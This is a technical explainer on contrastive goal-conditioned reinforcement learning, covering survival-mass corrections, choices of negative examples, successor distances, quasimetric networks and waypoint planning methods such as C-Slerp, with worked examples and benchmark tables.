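Suppose X in the two-route example is a cliff that ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and q = 1, FAST takes the agent to G for one step and then off the cliff. G is the only future state recorded, so every positive for FAST is G, and the critic learns an occupancy of 1. For SLOW it learns 0.9, because one positive in ten is W. The critic therefore ranks FAST above SLOW, although FAST's true occupancy of G is still 0.1.

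When X was an ordinary position, the later steps there held 90% of FAST's occupancy. Li and colleagues call the part of the occupancy that comes before any failure the survival mass:

Z(s, a) = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) · p(no failure by step h | s, a), summed over h = 1, 2, 3, …

Z is the probability that a randomly drawn future step comes before the failure. For a single recording with L valid future states, Z = 1 − γ^L. FAST has one valid future state, so Z = 0.1. SLOW never fails, so Z = 1. The true occupancy is Z times the rescaled occupancy, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for FAST and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for SLOW.

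The critic's score is a logarithm, so the correction adds log Z to it. If each action appears in half the training pairs, p(G) is 0.95, and the ideal scores are 0.05 for FAST and −0.05 for SLOW. Adding log 0.1 = −2.30 lowers FAST's score to −2.25. The gap between the two actions' scores is again 2.20, or log 9, as it was when X was an ordinary position.

Li and colleagues' Safe-CRL learns Z with the small extra network mentioned earlier. For each state and action, training draws a number of steps from the geometric distribution and labels the draw 1 if the agent had not failed by then and 0 if it had. The average label is Z, so a network trained to predict the label estimates Z. Because Z multiplies the occupancy, log Z has a coefficient of 1 in the score, and this coefficient needs no tuning.

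A second correction is necessary when the same action leads to failure only some of the time. Suppose an action takes the agent to G for one step and then over the cliff half the time, and to W permanently the other half. The true occupancies are 0.05 for G and 0.5 for W, so Z is 0.55. Standard training draws positives equally often from both kinds of trajectory, so it learns 0.5 for each position. Multiplying by Z would still give 0.275 for G, which is 5.5 times the true value.

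Safe-CRL therefore multiplies each pair's InfoNCE loss by the survival mass of its own recording. Trips over the cliff get a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1. The critic then learns 0.05/0.55 for G and 0.5/0.55 for W, and multiplying by Z = 0.55 gives the correct values, 0.05 and 0.5.

Both corrections assume that the critic's scores contain no offset that varies with the action. Safe-CRL controls such offsets only through the log-sum-exp penalty, so the correction is approximate in practice.

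Failure could instead be an extra state that the agent never leaves, like X in the original example. Li and colleagues considered and rejected this. Many pairs in a batch would share the failure state as a possible future, so it would need special treatment as a negative example, and no user would command it as a goal.

### Safe-CRL on twelve tasks

Li and colleagues tested Safe-CRL on twelve tasks. In two of them, a point robot or a car has to avoid obstacles, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it, so the robot never spends long at the goal. In the other ten, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a fixed goal without falling, and in some cases without stepping into pits. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and γ is 0.99. Each table entry gives the standard method's average first and Safe-CRL's second.

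| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56% → 46% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
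| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 6% → 32% |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 73% → 63% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 42% → 51% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 54% → 68% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Average time at the goal and survival time rose in every task, but in five of the ant tasks the robot reached its goal in fewer episodes. The corrected score still estimates occupancy, and a policy can raise its occupancy by staying longer at the goals it reaches while reaching fewer of them. On Ant Big Maze, time at the goal tripled while the share of episodes that reached the goal fell by ten percentage points. The standard method would have been the better choice on that maze if the robot only needed to reach the goal once.

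The largest gains were with the humanoid, which falls easily. Li and colleagues think that standard training gets stuck here. Most early recordings are short and end in a fall, and their positive examples get full weight. The critic then assigns high scores to the actions that led to the falls, and the policy collects more recordings like them. The humanoid's survival time stayed low throughout standard training, which is consistent with this explanation.

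A separate test shows that log Z accounts for most of the improvement. With 16-layer networks on Humanoid Goal, the standard method spent 14 steps at the goal. Weighting the loss raised this to 28, adding log Z instead raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297. The extra network increased training time by an average of 2.8%.

The size of these gains depends partly on the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues made the ground more slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints so that failures would be common. The advantage is likely to be smaller where robots rarely fall, since Z is then close to 1 for every action. Safe-CRL doesn't address harm that doesn't end the episode, such as scraping a wall, and it doesn't improve exploration. The trained robots still succeeded much more often in some directions than in others, even in symmetrical layouts.

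When a recording reaches its time limit without a failure, Safe-CRL labels any draw for the extra network that lands beyond the end as survived. With γ = 0.99, about 10% of draws from a full 1,000-step episode land there, so the estimate of Z will tend to be somewhat too high. With γ = 0.999, 63% would land there, and most of the labels would give no information about whether the robot was about to fall. Li and colleagues suggest treating these draws as censored data in future work.

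## What the negative examples do to the score

Positives set the numerator of the log ratio, and negatives set the denominator. The usual negatives are the futures of other pairs in the batch, but they could come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the ideal score for any source of negatives that doesn't depend on the state and action. Writing p⁻(g) for how often g appears among the negatives, it is

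f*(s, a, g) = log [ d(g | s, a) / p⁻(g) ]

plus any offset from the loss, such as the batch-size constant. When an agent compares two actions for one goal, p⁻(g) cancels. When it compares two goals after one action, p⁻ stays in the result:

f*(s, a, g) − f*(s, a, g′) = log [ d(g | s, a) / d(g′ | s, a) ] − log [ p⁻(g) / p⁻(g′) ]

### Why rare states look closer

In the two-route example with γ = 0.9 and q = 1, W scores higher than G after SLOW (0.69 against 0.59), although W's occupancy is 0.1 and G's is 0.9. The first term is larger for G by log 9, or 2.20. But G is ten times as common as W among the negatives (0.5 against 0.05), so the second term lowers G's score relative to W's by log 10, or 2.30.

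If the negatives are instead uniform over W, G and X, each position has p⁻ = 1/3, and the scores after SLOW become log 0.3 = −1.20 for W and log 2.7 = 0.99 for G. The order reverses and now matches the occupancies, although the agent's behaviour has not changed.

Under the usual negatives, W scores well because only SLOW leads there. If a fraction r of the training pairs take SLOW, then p(W) = 0.1r, and the ratio for W is 0.1/(0.1r) = 1/r. The occupancy cancels, so a position that the agent occupied for only one step in a thousand would get the same score as W if only SLOW led to it. W outscores G for every r below 1, and the gap grows as SLOW becomes rarer. At r = 0.1, W scores 2.30 and G scores 1.61.

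The scores also change as an agent collects data. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score for W after SLOW falls from 0.69 to 0.11 and the score for G falls from 0.59 to 0.09, although neither position has become harder to reach. So it is risky to read the inner product as a measure of nearness. Rare states score higher than common ones with the same occupancy, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring of several acceptable goals will tend to choose the rare ones.

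### Removing the denominator

Recommender systems have the same problem. They often train one encoder for users and one for items, using the other items in the batch as negatives, which penalises popular items. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which subtracts the logarithm of an item's batch frequency from its score inside the training loss. In the notation used here, the network's output then tends towards log d(g | s, a) plus an offset, with no p(g) term. Some bias remains because the remedy treats the positive as a random draw, although the positive is always in the batch.

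A shop can count how often each item appears, but a robot would have to estimate a density over camera images, which contrastive training avoids. Uniform negatives don't help either, because uniformly random pixels are static, and a critic could learn to reject static without learning anything about the task.

Myers and colleagues remove p(g) without estimating it. They score the goal as if the agent were already there, and subtract the ordinary score:

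f(g, a, g) − f(s, a, g) = log [ d(g | g, a) / d(g | s, a) ]

Both scores on the left contain −log p(g), so it cancels. An unknown offset c(g) would cancel too, so the method is useful with losses that leave such an offset in the score. The result, called the successor distance, is zero from a state to itself, which is not generally true of the raw score.

Myers and colleagues count the present state as one of its own future states. The occupancy of W is then 0.1 from W itself and 0.09 from the start after SLOW, so the distance to W is log(0.1/0.09) = 0.105. For an agent that stays at G, the distance to G is log(1/0.81) = 0.211, twice as much, because G is two steps away and W is one. W is still closer than G, but now because the agent gets there sooner, and the mix of actions in the data has no effect. Unlike occupancy, the distance also divides out how long the agent stays at each place.

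The subtraction requires the goal to be a full state, because the state-action encoder has to process it. It also can't improve the choice of action for a given goal, because it shifts every action's score equally. Myers and colleagues did achieve success rates of 68% and 75% on two datasets from a large ant maze, compared with 49% and 54% for contrastive reinforcement learning. But they attribute the gain to a network that enforces the triangle inequality, so the distance to a goal is never more than the distance through a waypoint.

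### Goals with few examples

Even with the right denominator, a rare goal's score can be inaccurate because the critic was trained on few positives for it. *ViSA* tries to fix this by giving each positive a companion state from later in the same trajectory, usually near the end of the episode, where ordinary sampling rarely picks states. Adding these states as positives would change the numerator, so *ViSA* estimates how much a state-action pair reveals about the positive and its companion together, then subtracts what it reveals about the companion once the positive is known, which leaves the original training objective.

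On a valve-turning task with a real three-fingered robot hand, the method reached about 60% success, roughly 1.5 times the standard method's rate. Both started from policies trained in simulation. The subtraction seems to matter, since a version without it did worse than standard contrastive training on a simulated valve task. A version that took the companion states from unrelated trajectories also did worse than standard training. Each of these simulation results averages only three training runs.

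### Where the ratio is undefined or unbounded

Estimating the ratio requires some data for both its numerator and its denominator. In the two-route example, the start state never appears as a future state, so its score as a goal is arbitrary. The same is true of a hard goal that the agent has not yet reached.

A score of minus infinity is correct for an action that never leads to the state, as with FAST and W. But if a state appears only among the positives, the ratio is infinite, and training keeps raising the score for as long as it runs. The scores can then fail to show which action is better. If G were missing from the negatives, the ideal scores of FAST and SLOW for G would both be infinite, although SLOW's occupancy of G is nine times higher. Li and colleagues therefore require p⁻(g) to be positive wherever positives occur. The usual negatives always meet this condition, but negatives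 from a separate source may not.

### Negatives from failed attempts

Huang and colleagues use a separate source in CauCRL, their method for demonstrators who know something the learner doesn't. Its negatives come from recordings of a non-expert, such as an agent acting at random. The ideal critic then satisfies

exp f*(s, a, g) = d(g | s, a) / P⁻(g)

where P⁻(g) is how often g appears in the non-expert recordings. The score compares what follows an action with what happens in those recordings, instead of with the average over the training pairs.

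Suppose the negatives in the two-route example come only from failed attempts, all of which took FAST. Of these negatives, 10% are G, 90% are X and none are W. The score for G is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 after SLOW and log(0.1/0.1) = 0 after FAST. The score for W is unbounded after SLOW and undefined after FAST. Replacing half of these negatives with the usual kind makes the score for W after SLOW finite.

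| Source of negatives | SLOW, W | SLOW, G | FAST, G | SLOW minus FAST, for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pairs' futures | 0.69 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 2.20 |
| Uniform over W, G and X | −1.20 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 2.20 |
| Failed attempts | unbounded | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Half failed attempts, half other pairs' futures | 1.39 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.20 |

The last column never changes, so negatives from failures can't by themselves teach an agent to avoid failing. They lower the scores of states that are common in failures, but by the same amount for every action. CauCRL's caution comes from its pessimistic model, which is trained partly on the same recordings.

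Failures are also an awkward source of negatives because they may never contain the goal, whose score the actor uses. Huang and colleagues expect their negative recordings to cover the undesirable states well. That helps the pessimistic model, but the ratio also requires the recordings to cover the goal.

### Features that stay constant within an episode

The usual negatives can also be too easy. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze, and each level has its own layout of walls. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a standard contrastive critic on recorded solutions. Their critic scores pairs of states and takes no action as input, because the game's rules are known and an agent can score the state each move would produce.

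The critic learned almost immediately to pick out positives almost perfectly. But the distances between its vectors corresponded poorly to the number of moves between states, and the vectors from each maze formed a tight, separate cluster. The critic had learned to match wall layouts, since a state and its future always share a layout and a random negative nearly always has a different one.

The log ratio shows how much of the score the layout can account for. Write c for the layout, p(c) for how common it is, and p(g | c) for how often g appears among futures with that layout. Since g shows its own layout, p(g) = p(c) · p(g | c). For a state s and a goal g with the same layout,

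log [ d(g | s) / p(g) ] = log [ d(g | s) / p(g | c) ] + log [ 1 / p(c) ]

The first term on the right describes progress within the maze. The second is a bonus for matching layouts. Ziarko and colleagues used 100,000 Sokoban trajectories. If each has its own layout, the bonus is log 100,000, or 11.5. If the two-route problem had that many layouts, the ideal scores for G would be 12.1 after SLOW and 9.9 after FAST.

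The gap is still 2.20, so an ideal critic would choose correctly, but training does little to move a network toward that ideal. In a batch of 512 independently drawn trajectories, a given pair shares its layout with another pair only about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, a critic that recognises only layouts can already identify the positive, which leaves almost no error for the loss to correct.

### Negatives from the same trajectory

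The remedy is to choose negatives that have the same layout as the positive. The negatives then follow p(g | c), and the ideal score becomes

f*(s, g) = log [ d(g | s) / p(g | c) ] + offset

The new objective removes the layout bonus. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) proves the general form of this result, in which both distributions are conditioned on a third variable. *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses the same construction for a different purpose, and Ziarko and colleagues build on it. Their paper shows that if the layout adds nothing to what the present state already reveals about the future, the new objective is a lower bound on the information a state carries about its future, minus the information the future carries about the layout.

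The denominator now depends on the state's layout. This doesn't affect the choice of move, because every move from a given state leads to a state with the same layout.

A designer may not know which features stay constant. Ziarko and colleagues' method, CRTR, doesn't require this knowledge. It draws several pairs from each trajectory in the batch, and the number per trajectory is called the repetition factor. With a factor of 2 and a batch of 512, each pair has one negative from its own trajectory and 510 from elsewhere. Even that one negative lowers the layout bonus from 11.5 to about 6.2 when there are 100,000 equally common layouts. More importantly, every pair now has a negative with the same layout, so layout alone can't distinguish it from the positive.

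In the two-route example, the critic would score SLOW and FAST the same if all the negatives came from the same trajectory. A trajectory that begins with SLOW contains only what follows SLOW, and all pairs begin at the start, so the negatives for SLOW would have the same distribution as its positives. The same is true of FAST, so every ratio would be 1. If half the negatives came from the same trajectory and half from the usual source, the scores for G would be 0.25 after SLOW and −1.10 after FAST. SLOW would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from 2.20 to 1.35.

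The experiments fit this calculation. Ziarko and colleagues found that using only in-trajectory negatives worsened performance. A repetition factor of 2 improved performance on every puzzle they tested, while much larger factors severely reduced it on many of them. Performance fell only slightly on Sokoban, where the layout never changes within an episode.

### Results on Sokoban and Rubik's Cube

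On 12-by-12 Sokoban boards with four boxes, CRTR's accuracy at picking out positives settled below 100% because some negatives now shared the positive's layout, but its distances matched the true number of moves much better. A search algorithm that used these distances to choose which positions to explore solved considerably more boards than one that used the standard critic's distances. Without search, success was low, probably because one wrong push can make a board unsolvable.

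Rubik's Cube has no fixed layout, but each turn leaves much of the cube unchanged. Ziarko and colleagues note that in the more scrambled part of a trajectory, counting mismatched stickers classifies pairs with 90% accuracy. A network can therefore use this shortcut much as it uses the walls in Sokoban.

In the simplest test, each move was the one that led to the state the critic rated closest to the solved cube. CRTR solved every test cube this way within 6,000 moves. Its solutions averaged 449 moves, against 1,830 for the standard critic. Both are long, since 26 moves are enough for any cube and beginners' methods take about 100. On the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, CRTR averaged 82 moves, against 120 for the standard critic.

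CRTR's advantage on the cube was smaller with best-first search, which always expands the most promising position found so far. With a limit of 6,000 positions, CRTR solved 63% of cubes and the standard critic 54%. The effect was larger in Sokoban, as the layout explanation predicts. But the Sokoban critic used a squared distance between vectors, so only the cube and 15-puzzle results are direct evidence about inner products.

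How the in-trajectory negatives enter the batch also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried adding one extra negative to each pair, either the first state of the trajectory, the last state or a random one, but none of these worked in Sokoban. They think this is because the extra states never serve as positives for another pair, so nothing stops training from pushing their vectors further and further away. This is clearest for the first state, which is never the future of anything in its trajectory, so its ideal score there is minus infinity. In CRTR, every negative is also the positive of another pair.

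### In-trajectory negatives for robots

Ziarko and colleagues also tested CRTR on recordings of a simulated robot hand. They measured how well the critic's distance to a trajectory's final state tracked the order of the time steps. The rank correlation was above 0.9 for CRTR and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the standard critic. The result surprised them because the recordings have no obvious equivalent of a wall layout. They suspect that the hand's initial position, which differs between recordings, plays a similar role.

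*Temporal Representations for Exploration* tried the same repetition factor in the contrastive model used to compute its agent's exploration reward. Negatives from the same episode improved exploration, most clearly for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze and a robot arm picking objects from a bin. Neither experiment tests an actor that uses the critic to choose actions for a commanded goal. The two-route calculation predicts that in-trajectory negatives would make such an actor worse, because they shrink the score gap between actions that lead to different trajectories.

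## What can be read from the vectors themselves

A trained critic assigns a vector to every state-action pair and every goal. The training data determine only the inner products between state-action vectors and goal vectors, and many different sets of vectors have the same inner products. Goals with nearby vectors are therefore not necessarily similar, and the goal whose vector is nearest to that of a state-action pair is not necessarily the easiest to reach.

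### Different vectors, same scores

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every φ(s, a) with Aφ(s, a) and every ψ(g) with A⁻ᵀψ(g), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every score stays the same:

(Aφ) · (A⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀψ = φ · ψ

The loss depends on the vectors only through their scores, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets. But the change alters lengths, angles and distances unless A is a rotation or a reflection.

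In the two-route example with γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the ideal scores after SLOW are 0.59 for G and 0.69 for W. The table shows an original and a transformed set of vectors, both of which give these scores. A doubles the first entry of φ and halves the second, and A⁻ᵀ does the opposite to ψ.

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| φ(start, SLOW) | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| ψ(G) | (0.59, 0) | (0.295, 0) |
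| ψ(W) | (0, 0.69) | (0, 1.38) |
| Scores of G and W | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.59 and 0.69 |
| Distances to G and W | 1.08 and 1.05 | 1.78 and 2.19 |
| Cosines with G and W | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.97 and 0.24 |

The nearest goal changes from W to G. The distance between the two goals' vectors also changes, from 0.91 to 1.41, so this distance does not reliably measure how similar the goals are.

Some relationships between vectors stay the same. A goal vector halfway between two other goal vectors stays halfway, because the same matrix multiplies all three. But the halfway point between a state-action vector and a goal vector has no fixed meaning, because different matrices multiply the two.

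A softmax over state-action pairs constrains the vectors even less. Adding the same vector u to every φ(s, a) shifts all the scores for a goal g by the same amount, u · ψ(g), which cancels in the loss.

Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) describe the policy in a figure caption as choosing the action whose vector is closest to the goal's. This is accurate only if all the action vectors have the same length. If ψ(g) = (1, 0), an action with the vector (1, 0) coincides with the goal and scores 1, while an action with the vector (3, 0) is further away and scores 3. The algorithm maximises the score, so it correctly picks the second action.

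### Scores built from cosines or distances

A designer can remove most of this freedom by building the score from a cosine or a distance. For a cosine, the encoders scale every vector to length 1, so the squared distance between φ and ψ is 2 − 2φ · ψ, and the nearest goal also has the highest score. If the vectors point in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections keep all their lengths at 1, and these preserve every distance.

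The disadvantage is a limited range. Two cosines differ by at most 2, so a plain cosine critic can't represent a ratio above e², about 7.4, between two actions' occupancies of a goal. In the two-route example the ratio is 9. Dividing the cosine by a small number, called the temperature, widens the range. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* uses a temperature of 0.1 in training, which allows scores from −10 to 10.

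Other critics use a negative distance, −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖. Wantlin and colleagues use this form, although their printed definition omits the minus sign. The log ratio can be positive but a negative distance cannot, so the score needs an added offset unless the loss leaves an offset undetermined.

Distances also constrain one another, because the distance from φ(FAST) to ψ(W) can't exceed the length of a detour through ψ(G) and φ(SLOW). Suppose the score is 0.69 minus the distance, where 0.69 is the smallest constant that allows the correct score for SLOW and W. If the scores for G are also correct, the detour has length 2.30 + 0.11 + 0 = 2.41. The score for FAST and W is then at least 0.69 − 2.41 = −1.72, which implies an occupancy of at least 0.009, even though FAST never visits W. A larger constant loosens this limit, and an inner product of vectors with enough entries doesn't have it.

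### The successor distance

Travel time often depends on direction. Climbing a mountain, for example, takes longer than sliding back down. A quasimetric is a distance that, unlike an ordinary one, may differ by direction. It is zero from a state to itself, positive between different states, and obeys the triangle inequality.

The successor distance, the difference of two scores that Myers and colleagues use to cancel the goal marginal, is a quasimetric. For a fixed policy, and leaving out the action for now, it is

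δ(s, g) = log [ d(g | g) / d(g | s) ]

To see why the triangle inequality holds, let H be the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. After that, its future is the same as if it had started at g, but H steps later, so every visit has its weight multiplied by γ^H. Counting the present state as one of its own futures, this gives

d(g | s) = E[γ^H] · d(g | g), and so δ(s, g) = −log E[γ^H]

Each step on the SLOW route therefore adds log(1/0.9) = 0.105, which matches the distances to W and G found earlier. The goal here is the state of standing still at G. FAST crosses G without stopping, so it never reaches that state and its distance to the goal is infinite.

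Now add a waypoint w. One way to reach g is to go to w first and then on to g. Under a fixed policy that looks only at the current state, what happens after w doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so

E[γ^H(s, g)] ≥ E[γ^H(s, w)] · E[γ^H(w, g)]

Taking negative logarithms gives δ(s, g) ≤ δ(s, w) + δ(w, g). On the SLOW route the two sides are equal, because every trip to G goes through W.

The direct distance between two states and the distance through an intermediate state differ when the route is random. Myers and colleagues give an example in which a starting state leads to either of two middle states with equal probability, and both then lead to the same end state. With γ = 0.9, the distance from start to end is 0.211. Each middle state is one step from the start, but its distance is 0.105 + log 2 = 0.80 because half the trips miss it. Adding 0.105 for the second step makes the distance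 through either middle state 0.90.

When the arrival time is fixed and the agent can stay at the goal, the distance equals the number of steps times log(1/γ). Myers and colleagues include this factor in their worked examples but omit it when they remark that the distance equals the number of steps. A distance of 2.1 therefore means about 20 steps if γ = 0.9 and about 210 if γ = 0.99.

### Joining recordings with the triangle inequality

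For an agent that chooses its actions, the paper defines the successor distance as the minimum over all policies, and its main theorem proves that this minimum obeys the triangle inequality. Contrastive training instead estimates the distance under the policy that collected the data. That distance also obeys the inequality if a single fixed policy collected all the data, but it can violate it if the data combines recordings from several policies.

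Suppose again that half the recordings take SLOW to W and continue to X, while the other half begin at W and go to G. The distance from the start to W is 0.105, and from W to G it is −log(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.80. The distance from the start to G should therefore be at most 0.90. But no recording goes from the start to G, so the distance estimated from the data is infinite.

A quasimetric network can't represent such a violation. Myers and colleagues use a metric residual network, which gives each state a vector and computes the distance from x to y as the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. The second is the largest amount by which any entry of x's vector exceeds the matching entry of y's, or zero if none does. If x's vector has the single entry 3 and y's has the single entry 1, the distance is 2 + 2 = 4 from x to y and 2 + 0 = 2 from y to x.

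If this network fits the distances from the start to W and from W to G, it must put G within 0.90 of the start. That is the correct distance for a policy that goes from W to G half the time. The network can therefore join recordings without TD learning. But the fit is a compromise, because the start and G appear together only as a negative pair, so the loss keeps pushing them apart.

In a two-dimensional navigation task where many trips required combining recordings, the method reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best alternative. Myers and colleagues also tested two versions of the method on the AntMaze benchmark, in which a four-legged robot learns from fixed recordings. The one-step version trains the quasimetric network directly, with an added offset for each goal. The two-step version first trains an ordinary inner-product critic, then fits the network to differences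 between the critic's scores. Quasimetric RL uses the same kind of network but is trained to fit the number of steps. The table shows success rates.

| Maze and dataset | One-step | Two-step | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 90.3% | 97.0% | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| U-maze, diverse | 90.3% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Medium, play | 78.0% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| Medium, diverse | 83.0% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
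| Large, play | 68.0% | 59.2% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Large, diverse | 74.5% | 63.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |

The one-step version beat contrastive RL on every dataset, with the largest gains on the large mazes. The two-step version was no better than contrastive RL on the medium mazes, so converting an existing critic seems less reliable than training the network directly. All the networks were small. The results use each method's best performance during training, which probably inflates all the numbers somewhat.

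### From recorded distances to shortest distances

The triangle inequality can join recorded routes, but it doesn't remove the average over the actions taken along them. If only one in twenty visits to W leads to G, the distance from W to G is −log(0.9 × 0.05) = 3.10. For an agent that goes straight to G, it would be −log(0.9) = 0.105.

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds two constraints to fix this, in a method called temporal metric distillation (TMD).

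- The distance from a state to any action available there is zero, because the agent is free to choose that action. From W, the action of heading for G is then at distance 0, and G is 0.105 beyond it. By the triangle inequality, G is at most 0.105 from W and 0.211 from the start by SLOW.
- The value of e^(−δ) for an action must equal γ times its average over the next states. This handles chance events. In the example with two middle states, the triangle inequality only shows that the end state is within 0.90. Averaging over the two middle states gives the exact distance of 0.211.

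TMD starts from the contrastive estimate and adds penalties for breaking these constraints. Myers and colleagues prove that enforcing them exactly gives the optimal distance if the data cover every state and action. The resulting score no longer describes the recorded behaviour.

They compared TMD with the 2024 distance method and contrastive RL on the OGBench benchmark. Its "stitch" datasets test whether a method can combine separate recordings, and its "teleport" mazes move the robot at random. These are some of the success rates:

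| Task | TMD | 2024 distance method | Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 81.5% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37.3% | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 68.5% | 64.8% | 36.2% |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 23.0% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Ant, teleport maze, explore | 49.6% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| Ant, giant maze, images, navigate | 40.1% | 37.3% | 47.2% |

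As the theory predicts, the quasimetric methods did best relative to contrastive RL on tasks where the agent had to combine recordings. On the two "navigate" tasks in the table, contrastive RL matched or beat TMD. TMD's success rate was only 2.7% on the ant's giant stitch maze and 29% on a point maze with teleporters, where a method with no contrastive loss reached 44%.

A quasimetric can be learned without the contrastive loss. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) fit the distance from an action to a goal using the distance to that goal from a state k steps later in the same recording, with a factor of γ^k for the steps between. They prove only that the resulting policy is at least as good as the policy that collected the data, but their method handled simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and combined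 skills on a real robot arm.

### Finding waypoints by interpolation

A distance doesn't specify which states lie along the way. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, showed that under certain assumptions an agent can find them by averaging vectors. Their critic takes no action and uses a squared distance:

f(s, g) = −½ ‖Pψ(s) − ψ(g)‖²

P is a learned matrix that turns the vector of the present state into a prediction of a future state's vector. Training also limits the average squared length of the vectors to c per entry.

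The main assumption is that the vectors of visited states follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with variance c in every direction. This supplies the goal marginal, which is usually unknown. The log occupancy is the score plus log p(g), up to a constant, so the density of a future state's vector ψ is proportional to

exp(−½ ‖Pψ(s) − ψ‖²) · exp(−‖ψ‖² / 2c)

This is another Gaussian, with mean c/(c + 1) · Pψ(s).

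A good waypoint w must be likely to follow s and likely to lead to g. By Bayes' rule, its probability is proportional to p(w | s) · p(g | w), which is again Gaussian in the waypoint's vector. If P is the identity matrix, the mean is

[ ψ(s) + ψ(g) ] / [ c/(c + 1) + (c + 1)/c ]

For large c, the denominator is close to 2 and the mean is the midpoint of the two vectors. For smaller c, the mean moves towards zero, where states are most common under the assumption. If the vectors have one entry each, 1 and 3, the mean is 2.0 for c = 100 and 1.6 for c = 1. If P is a rotation and c is large, the mean is halfway between a forward prediction from s and a backward prediction from g.

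To act on the estimate, an agent can look up the recorded state whose vector is nearest to it. With an ordinary inner-product critic, which state is nearest could depend on the arbitrary matrix A. Here, the critic uses squared distance and the vectors are spread equally in all directions, so the vectors can vary only by rotations and reflections. These don't change distances, so the nearest state is well defined.

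Eysenbach and colleagues tested the idea in a two-dimensional maze with a simple controller that could reach only nearby points. Giving the controller interpolated waypoints raised its success rate on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%. Interpolating between principal components, a standard linear summary of the data, did not help. On recordings of a robot hand opening a door, the method predicted held-out intermediate states more accurately than the alternatives. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how much errors in the assumptions affect the waypoints.

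For several waypoints, the published formula spaces the estimates evenly between the two endpoints and applies the rotation once to each endpoint, however many waypoints there are. The result is exact for a single waypoint or when P is the identity. In other cases, the exact solution applies the rotation once for every segment of the route.

### C-Slerp: planning on a sphere

C-Slerp, the planning method in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (October 2026), does apply it once per segment. Its vectors lie on the unit sphere, and it scores pairs of states by ψ(s)ᵀRψ(g), where R is a learned rotation. The score is highest when ψ(g) = Rᵀψ(s), so Rᵀ predicts the direction of a state one geometrically distributed jump ahead. An ordinary critic that takes actions as input, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), trains the policy.

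The log probability of a chain of waypoints is the sum of the scores between neighbours, plus the log of how common each waypoint is, up to a constant. C-Slerp assumes that the vectors of visited states are spread uniformly over the sphere, which makes every waypoint equally common, so the log probability depends only on the scores. The best chain of K waypoints then has a closed form. The planner rotates the goal's vector back by K + 1 jumps, places K evenly spaced points on the arc from ψ(s) to the result, and rotates each point forward by its number of jumps.

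C-Slerp uses the same rotation to choose K, the number of waypoints. Suppose the vectors have two entries, each jump rotates them by 30 degrees, and the goal is 90 degrees ahead of the current state. Three jumps lead exactly to the goal, so the best plan has two waypoints, at 30 and 60 degrees. C-Slerp computes the cosine between the predicted direction and the goal, which is 0.5, 0.87, 1 and 0.87 for zero, one, two and three waypoints. It then samples K from a softmax over these cosines with a temperature of 0.1, which gives two waypoints a probability of 65%.

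The uniformity assumption is only an approximation. The paper justifies it by showing that the loss spreads vectors apart, and that a uniform distribution is the most spread out. But the simulated ant's state has 29 dimensions, so a network maps its states onto a surface of at most 29 dimensions. That surface can't evenly cover the 127-dimensional sphere on which the 128-entry vectors lie, so some interpolated points may correspond to no real state. In the maze tests, though, the positions whose vectors were nearest to the waypoints lay along the path to the goal.

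Every ten steps, C-Slerp makes a new plan and gives the policy the furthest waypoint whose cosine with the chosen action's vector is at least 0.4. This is only a rough test of whether the policy can reach a waypoint, because it compares scores between goals, and those scores also depend on how common each goal is and on an offset c(g) that the critic's loss leaves free. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4 worked about equally well on most of the tasks tested.

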